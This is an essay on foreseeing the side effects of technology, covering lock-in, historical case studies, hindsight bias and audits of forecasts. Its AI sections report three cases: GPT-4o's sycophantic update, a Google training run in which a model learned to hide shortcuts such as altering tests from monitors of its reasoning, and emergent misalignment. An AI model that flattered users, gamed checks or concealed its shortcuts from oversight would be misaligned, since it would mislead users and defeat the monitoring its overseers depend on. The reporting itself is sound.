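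Video recorders are a good example of a market in which an early lead did not last. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. In 1977 RCA introduced a machine using the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, while Betamax machines could record for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

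Second-degree path dependence matters more for foresight than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. They say that such outcomes are not inefficient "in any meaningful sense", because nobody could have chosen better with the knowledge available. That may be right as a defence of markets. But if a city builds itself around a fuel and later discovers that the exhaust damages children's brains, its residents face both the harm and a large bill for ending it. Even if nobody is at fault, that is a good reason to follow Collingridge's advice and keep the cost of such corrections low.

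### What later evidence supports

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose repeatedly between competing platforms. In sixty runs, the players never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a large head start (quoted in Klein, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, 2009). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lay more "in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Their conclusion goes too far, because the players had not spent years learning one platform, and David's explanation depended on that kind of investment.

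Research on Sholes's typewriter has undermined the idea that QWERTY was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that neighbouring type bars jammed when the typist used them in succession, and that Sholes gave such bars to letters that rarely occur together. They report only 146 such clashes for QWERTY in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, against 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. So QWERTY was an excellent choice for the machine of 1873, and Galbraith and Kay want economists to stop using it as an example of path dependence. But Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had earlier concluded that his evidence on the keyboard's origins strongly supported David.

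The two readings are closer than they look. Arthur wrote in 1983 that lock-in most often begins with a technology that suits the conditions of its time, and that those conditions then change. Phones have no metal bars to jam, but most people still type on QWERTY. Users can now switch layouts for free in a few seconds, though they would then have to relearn how to type. Few switch, either because the gain is small or because habits are hard to break. The evidence supports lasting dependence on an early choice, but not a large loss from it.

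### Lock-in in AI

Nvidia's position in AI chips resembles that of QWERTY in David's account. Programmers have written software for CUDA, the company's programming platform, since 2007. This body of software makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer and makes switching to other chips more expensive. The largest developers can nevertheless use other chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips, alongside Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's. A company of that size can pay engineers to adapt its software, which a university laboratory may not be able to afford.

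Businesses that build on AI models seem to change providers fairly rarely. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, 11% had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. But those that stayed may simply have been satisfied. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, so its early lead did not keep competitors out. One likely reason is that the market was growing quickly, and many customers were choosing a provider for the first time.

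Switching between AI providers is easiest when they use the same request format. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can redirect an application by changing a few lines of code. Checking that the application still works takes longer, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another.

Users can also become personally attached to a technology. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o. The company had apparently not anticipated that users with no software to rewrite would find it hard to switch. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

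People who download an open-weight model avoid this problem, since the developer cannot take their copies away. They can also move the model to another computing company if prices rise.

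## Case histories and the problem of hindsight

For most technologies that did harm, historians can establish what people knew at the start, who objected, which tests the makers ran and when someone identified the harm. These facts help to show why people missed it. The science needed to foresee the harm may not have existed (ignorance), someone may have warned of the danger and been ignored (a neglected warning), or the makers may not have run a test that they could have run (a missing test).

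| Case | Introduced | Harm identified | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | Ignorance |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1970s | Neglected warning |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | Missing test |
| Facebook's News Feed | 2006 | About 2016 | Ignorance, then neglected warnings |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Missing test |
| Google training run | Never released | By October 2026 | A mistake in carrying out the training |

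### CFCs and leaded petrol

The American engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in developing both leaded gasoline and CFCs. His team at General Motors began work on CFCs in 1928 because the gases then used in refrigerators could poison people or catch fire. Midgley tested the new gas for those dangers. In 1930 he demonstrated its safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

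Nobody warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which scientists had barely discovered. According to Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, they confirmed its existence in 1931 and its role in blocking harmful ultraviolet light in 1934. They still didn't know that CFCs, whose stability made them safe in a kitchen, are stable enough to drift up to the ozone layer intact. Sunlight then splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air all over the world, but wrote in 1973 that they were no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger a year later. Andrews points out that they used known chemistry, so somebody might have made the argument a few years sooner, but hardly in 1930.

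People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when Midgley found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died after making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the greater danger was to the public, because the exhaust would poison people so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anybody noticed.

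The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but said that wider use might create hazards it could not have detected and that the research must continue. The government didn't continue it, and for decades most of the research, including Robert Kehoe's, came from the industry.

In the 1970s, researchers found that children with more lead in their bodies scored lower on intelligence tests, even when they had no symptoms of poisoning. Henderson was right that the fuel would slowly harm the public, but he had not predicted this effect and could not have said which harm would matter most. The case is therefore partly one of ignorance. Still, the committee had asked for the kind of long study that could have revealed the effect.

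### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative with fewer side effects than its rivals. Pregnant women also took it for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs and other defects. The drug had not harmed animals in the company's tests, but the company had not tested it on pregnant animals. Some other drug companies already ran such tests.

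Testing thalidomide on pregnant animals before it was sold might not have revealed the harm to fetuses. Rats, the obvious choice, show little of the damage, while rabbits show it clearly. A company that tested only pregnant rats might have sold the drug with even more confidence.

Andrews puts more blame on what happened after the launch. The company sold the drug over the counter without first trying it on a small number of people, disregarded doctors' early reports of harm and kept no log of them. Doctors who saw an affected baby had little way of knowing that others had seen the same thing. In 1961 two doctors, one in West Germany and one in Australia, linked the babies' condition to the drug, and most countries had withdrawn it by the end of that year.

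The United States did not approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application, and none of them was satisfied with the data. The medical officer, Frances Kelsey, was worried about nerve damage in adults and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but she had not predicted malformed limbs. Because the company had to show that the drug was safe and could not, her review prevented a harm that nobody had foreseen.

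### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook introduced the News Feed, a page of updates that software selects for each user, in September 2006. Within days, several hundred thousand people had joined protests against it, objecting that it announced every change in their lives to everyone they knew. Facebook responded with new privacy controls. Few protesters worried about hoaxes or political hatred, and they had little reason to, because most users were students and the feed mainly carried news about friends. Publishers and political parties came to depend on it only later. Andrews says that people compared social media with the printing press early on and expected both good and bad changes, but these expectations were too vague for an engineer to know what to fix.

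Later warnings were more specific. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and shares. Its researchers warned that publishers and political parties were responding with angrier posts, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021. Facebook is therefore an example of two causes, each at a different date.

Andrews observes that companies of this kind hold local trials only to confirm that a product works technically. Trials of social effects would have been harder to design, because the effects may appear only when nearly everyone uses the product, and researchers still disagree about how large they are. Andrews writes that such algorithms have spurred partisanship and violence on an unprecedented scale. But when researchers led by Andrew Guess gave thousands of Facebook users a feed in date order for three months around the 2020 US election,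 the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment is good evidence about what the algorithm does to one person over a few months, but it can't show how the algorithm changed what politicians and newspapers chose to write.

### Two cases from AI

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI was then serving 500 million people a week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

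The danger of sycophancy was well known. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model. The company measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, tested for dangerous uses, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it with a small number of users. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. Some of the staff felt that the model was slightly "off", but the test users liked it, and the company released it.

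The trial with users was particularly unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model more flattering. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

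The Google case never reached the public. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it gets a high score without properly doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks a program. Developers read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing, but penalizing it can teach the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. OpenAI researchers had already demonstrated this in work that thezvi discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

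The same thing happened at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, there were 1,260 at the end, 459 of them unmentioned.

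This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google knew of the hazard and had a policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is closest to what Merton called error, though an automatic check on what the penalty could affect might have caught it.

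### Hindsight bias

All these verdicts come from people who know what happened, so they are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured this bias in experiments he published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

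Fischhoff gave one group only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each group read a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Among English-speaking students, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than those who hadn't been told the result. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

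This alone might have been sensible, since learning who won a war can teach people something about the two armies. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, the rise was 8.7 points. He and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

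Later research supports the basic finding. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, covering young and old people in many countries and decisions from medical diagnosis to business start-ups. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of those who don't.

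In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. At that rate, a side effect they would have given a 5% chance beforehand would seem in hindsight to have had about a 9% chance. That difference could affect a lawsuit, but it would not make an obscure danger look obvious.

However, these experiments probably understate the problem for case histories, because every student had a list of the four possible outcomes. In 1930 nobody had a list that included damage to the ozone layer. Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes the probability people give it, but coverage depends on whether they would have thought of the outcome at all.

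Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important. The account of the war said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the importance of this statement at 5.78 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Historians face the same difficulty with warnings. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its testers' unease had been "hinting at something important". It may have been, but the update was one of several that year, and the company did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out well.

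Roese and Vohs add that a good story increases the bias, because a clear chain of causes makes the ending seem inevitable. A well-written case history may therefore mislead more than a dull one. Roese and Vohs report that people become less biased if they consider other explanations for what happened. They also distinguish learning from judging. Thalidomide is an excellent reason to test new drugs for effects in pregnancy, but it doesn't show that the danger should have been as plain in 1957 as it is now.

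### Cases that nobody writes up

Case histories would be an unrepresentative sample even if historians could forget how each case turned out, because people write books about disasters and seldom about side effects that somebody foresaw and prevented. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States is famous only because the drug went on sale elsewhere. If every country had refused it, thalidomide would be an obscure sedative that never reached the market.

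This weakens some of the lessons that Andrews draws from CFCs, thalidomide, the News Feed and drones. He finds that testing did not seem to help anyone anticipate the unintended consequences of any of the four, and suggests that open discussion may work better than analysis. But he chose them as well-known technological disasters, and when testing reveals a serious harm in time, there is usually no disaster to study. Andrews calls his findings suggestive and says that the lack of testing needs more investigation.

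Case histories also leave out warnings that proved false. Suppose companies introduce 200 new chemicals and critics warn about 60 of them. Ten of the 200 turn out to be harmful, including eight that the critics had warned about. A historian who studies the ten will find a neglected warning in eight, and may conclude that companies ignore good advice. In the terms used earlier, the critics' coverage was 80%. But their accuracy, which the historian can't calculate from the ten cases, was 8 ÷ 60, or about 13%. A government that had acted on every warning would have banned 52 harmless chemicals.

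A few researchers have looked for false alarms. In the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reported on 88 alleged examples and accepted only four as genuine, among them the American response to swine flu in 1976. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. This finding helps answer critics who say that regulators always panic over nothing. But it doesn't show how accurate warnings are in general, because Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it, which excludes mistaken warnings that everyone ignored.

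It can also be hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that prevented harm. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

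## Audits that compare predictions with outcomes

An auditor checks every prediction on a list written in advance. Because the list includes warnings that did not come true, which historians of disasters leave out, the auditor can calculate how accurate the predictions were.

Most audits deal with forecasts of which technologies would exist by a given date, which is a different task from foreseeing their side effects. Someone in 1967 could have correctly predicted the mobile phone without foreseeing that people would text while driving.

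### Forecasts of new technologies

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a pioneer of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the predictions from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, those that had not yet come true got a 3, and wrong or absurd ones got a 4 or 5. About 45% of the predictions averaged 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The experts gave some of their best grades to satellite broadcasts and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

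The pass mark was fairly strict. A forecast that five experts rated 2 and three rated 3 would average 2.375 and fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

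Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant this literally, since they also denied trying to predict the future. He notes that the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies chances of between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each of the first 100 more than 83% likely, which would make them badly overconfident.

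*The Year 2000* did slightly worse in a later audit. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports on subjects from spacecraft to farming. A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 32 forecasts that Mullins could check from *The Year 2000*, 12 succeeded, or 37.5%. Some of the 32 came from outside Kahn and Wiener's famous list, such as a forecast of the size of the American population aged 14 and over.

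Across the 16 reports, 152 of 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Forecasts about population succeeded most often, at 41%, and those about the economy least often, at 19% (17 of 91).

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier audit that Mullins also worked on, used the same 30% rule. In that audit, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. But in the 2018 audit, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, although all of them looked at least ten years ahead. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did about as well as those for ten. The choice of reports may explain the difference, because the foundation that commissioned the 2018 audit picked them partly for their analytical rigour.

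The two audits also differ on experts. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasters who used quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In the 2018 audit, expert opinion did badly on almost every measure, with only 10 successes in 61 forecasts. But 60 of those 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which was itself flawed. For example, one of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which was already such a weapon, had been in use since 1942.

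Kott and Perconti (2018) reported the best results, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. The average score was 76%. As in Albright's audit, forecasts about information scored higher (87%) than those about physical things such as guns and vehicles (65%).

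The lowest-scoring category was weapons that hit visible targets, at 50%, partly because some pairs of forecasts contradicted each other, so at most one forecast in each pair could come true. One forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and another was that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry a laser weapon. The list had a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

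| Audit | Forecasts scored | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average mark of 2 or better from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

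Much of the gap comes from the different tests for success. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1995 that armies would have a certain guided shell in 2020, and one army was using it experimentally by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, because the shell existed by 2020. Mullins would count it as a failure, because the shell was fifteen years early and Mullins allowed a 25-year forecast an error of only seven and a half years. Both tests are valid, but a general who wants to know what the enemy may have by 2020 would prefer the first, while a factory manager who has to order machinery would prefer the second.

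Kott and Perconti also excluded forecasts that were too vague to judge, which probably raised the score, since vague forecasts are hard to count as successes. They reworded "X may be possible if research succeeds" as "X will be available", which made the forecasters look more confident than they were.

The foundation Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the 2018 audit, concluded that it was hard to learn much from such studies. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and many had used vague words. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts", for example, may have come true in any of several decades, depending on what counts as reliable. Recent forecasts can also be hard to score. In January 2026 an AI forecaster predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed to have failed, but the forecaster found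 this less clear when scoring it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster could score 100% by predicting only that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Mullins tried to account for this by calculating how often a random guess would succeed. The calculation assumed that an event could happen at any time in a 59-year period and that the permitted window was about 11 years wide on average, which gives a random guess roughly a one in five chance (Mullins's exact figure was 21%). Open Philanthropy did not find this convincing. Some events are much easier to date than a random guess implies. For example, a forecaster could have closely estimated when the world's population would reach six billion by extending the past trend.

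Mullins reported that every method did better than guessing, even expert opinion, which succeeded less than 21% of the time, below the rate for guessing. Mullins reasoned that the shortfall could have been due to chance. That is possible, but it shows only that the experts may have been no worse than guessers. The evidence for extending numerical trends is much better, because those forecasts succeeded almost half the time.

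### Environmental impact statements

Developers in many countries must predict a project's effects on its surroundings before they get permission to build. These predictions are numerous, and they are more relevant to side effects than forecasts of laser weapons are.

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) looked at 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the documents. They could check only 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

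The other 377 predictions could not be checked, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. Accuracy across the full set would be 44% (383 ÷ 865) if all of these were wrong and 88% if all were right. The true figure is probably not near either end, but predictions that are vague or concern unmeasured effects are not a random sample, so there is no good reason to assume that it is 79%.

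A 1991 Australian audit by Ralf Buckley gave a much lower figure of 44%. Buckley considered only predictions that were numerical, important and testable, and measured how close each number came to the actual effect. If a quarry's owners predicted 50 tonnes of dust and it produced 100, the prediction would be 50% accurate on this kind of measure, while a British auditor might have marked a prediction of "some increase in dust" as accurate. The two figures therefore don't show that British developers were better at prediction. Buckley also found that accuracy averaged 33% where the effect turned out worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere, which is more worrying because people most need accurate predictions when the effects are worse than expected.

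Wood and colleagues also reported "only six unpredicted impacts" in the 28 projects. If each of the 383 accurate predictions described an effect that occurred, the predictions would have covered 383 of the 389 effects, or 98%.

Coverage was probably lower. Many predictions in impact statements are of little or no effect, and a correct prediction of no effect does not count towards coverage. The auditors were also more likely to notice effects that somebody had already written down. Both the developer and the auditor could easily have missed an effect that appeared ten miles away or twenty years later. Still, six is a small number, and it is reasonable to think that planners are fairly good at listing the local effects of familiar projects such as bypasses, because they have seen many of them before.

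### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI, which is unlike anything most people have seen before. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

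Some of the errors were large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. By Todd's account, it solved one in September 2026.

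Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scores. On a test like FrontierMath, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so rapid improvement is easy to miss when scores are low.

Most of the questions depended on how fast AI would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would get nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. The misses are therefore not all separate evidence. Todd was also marking his own work, though harshly. He and most other forecasters were right on one important point, that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or GDP.

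A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups were too cautious about AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups were far too hopeful about climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was about 10,000.

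Unlike the older audits, the tournament also had a proper baseline, a simple rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did no better than this rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not clearly beat the rule.

A group that expected rapid AI progress predicted AI's results on tests of its abilities well, but predicted its effects less well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions about the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter about AI, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

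| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on a set of programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on a set of cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that those who expected revenue to triple would have fallen well short even with the correct figure. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening.

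It seems likely that effects are harder to forecast than abilities, though five rows and a risk rating are too few to prove it. A test score can't exceed 100%, and forecasters can plot its history, while revenue and public worry depend on what millions of people decide to do.

All of these forecasters answered questions that somebody else had thought of. Emergent misalignment, discovered in 2025, is a better test of whether people can foresee a surprise. Researchers trained a well-behaved language model a little further on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

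In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, says he knows of no theory that had predicted this. His team also ran what he calls "a little survey", asking people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising. They did not expect it. This method helps avoid hindsight bias because the respondents didn't know the result, but a small survey can't show how rare the right prediction was.

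The effect also arose by accident. Evans explains that Anthropic had trained some models to answer any request, however harmful, so that its staff could measure what a model without safeguards might do. Those models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own. Nobody had made a forecast about this, so an audit of forecast accuracy would have missed it.

### Failure lists in hospitals

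Kott and Perconti's audit also leaves out technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they regard as perhaps its most serious limitation. To measure what share of events the forecasts covered, an auditor has to start with a record of what happened and look for each event among the earlier predictions.

Two British hospital studies compared predictions from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with outcomes. In an FMEA, a team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. Engineers have long used the method for aircraft and cars.

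Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams that had each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin in 2009. They compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Thirteen of the 22 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

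Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did the same for lung radiotherapy at a cancer centre. A team of seven doctors, physicists and radiographers listed 36 possible failures, which took about 30 hours of staff time. The centre had treated 750 patients over two years and recorded 38 relevant incidents. The list covered 25 of these incidents (66%). Of the 13 it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff failed to take a weekly scan, and in another they failed to tell a patient about a change in treatment. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer called unpredictable.

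In both studies, the problems the teams missed were mostly omissions and delays. The method may be the reason, since a team studying a diagram of a process will ask how a nurse could give the wrong dose but may not consider what happens if no nurse comes.

Both studies included very few incidents. If we treat the incidents as a random sample, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 39% to 77% in the antibiotic study, and from 50% to 79% in the radiotherapy study. But staff reported the incidents voluntarily, so the sample was not random. People may be more likely to report a missed dose than a mistake they would rather forget.

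Coverage also depends on how broadly a team describes each failure. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted "a plan that the machine cannot deliver" as a single item, although it could have many causes. A broader description, such as "something goes wrong with the plan", would have covered even more incidents without being useful.

Some incidents also matter more than others. None of the 38 in the radiotherapy study was worse than a minor radiation incident, and many of those the list missed were about scheduling. The list might have scored better if the auditors had weighted each incident by the harm it could do. But both teams were studying treatments that their hospitals already used every week, and the records of missed antibiotic doses were in the hospitals' own database before the teams met. People who try to foresee the failures of a new technology have no such records, so they will probably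 do worse.

An FMEA is supposed to rank failures as well as list them, which would help with the problem of long lists. The usual method is to score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. Shebl and colleagues explain that this is unsound because a severity score of 8 is worse than a score of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the products mean little. A minor failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) and a serious one that happens rarely (8 × 3 × 8) can both score 192, though few patients would think them equally urgent.

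The likelihood scores did not match the reports either. The antibiotic teams expected most of their listed failures to happen at least once a month, but the researchers found only 22 relevant reports from three years. Either the teams overestimated how often failures happen or most failures never reached the database, and we can't tell which from the study.

### Risks in AI model cards

No one has published a comparable coverage figure for AI, but Pooja Rao and colleagues made a useful start in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risks. They compared these with risks in the research literature and with harms reported in the public AI Incident Database.

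Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers gave more space to wider effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the recorded incidents. This suggests that both groups tend to overlook harm that comes from how people use a model after its release. A scammer who clones a voice, for example, is using a model that works as its developer intended.

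The comparison measures what each group emphasised, which is different from coverage, the share of incidents that the cards warned about. Suppose that fraud makes up 2% of the risks on model cards and 20% of recorded incidents. The developers could still have foreseen most of the fraud, because a single sentence on a voice model's card, such as "criminals could use this to impersonate people", covers every such incident involving that model. The shares can also match when coverage is zero. Bias might make up 30% of both the risks and the incidents, for example, while the cards warn only about biased language and the incidents all involve biased medical scans.

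To measure coverage, researchers would have to identify the model involved in each incident and check whether its card had mentioned that kind of harm beforehand. This would be slow, and often impossible, because news reports of a fraud seldom name the model.

### Shared blind spots

The obvious remedy when a list of predicted failures is too short is to ask more people. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting any given failure, independently of the others. The chance that all five reviewers on a team miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they should find about 83% of the failures.

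Now suppose that 40% of the failures are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they all trained in the same profession. Each of them still has a 30% chance of spotting any given one of the rest.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | 40% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |

With a shared blind spot, fifteen extra reviewers raise the total from 50% to 60%, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

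Comparing the reviewers' lists will not reveal failures that neither reviewer can see. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. A manager could do the same with two reviewers by multiplying the lengths of their lists and dividing by the number of items on both. If there are 100 failures, 40 of them invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer finds about 18 of the other 60, with about 5.4 on both lists, the estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 5.4 = 60. The manager will learn that the reviewers have missed many failures, but the estimate will exclude the 40 that neither could see.

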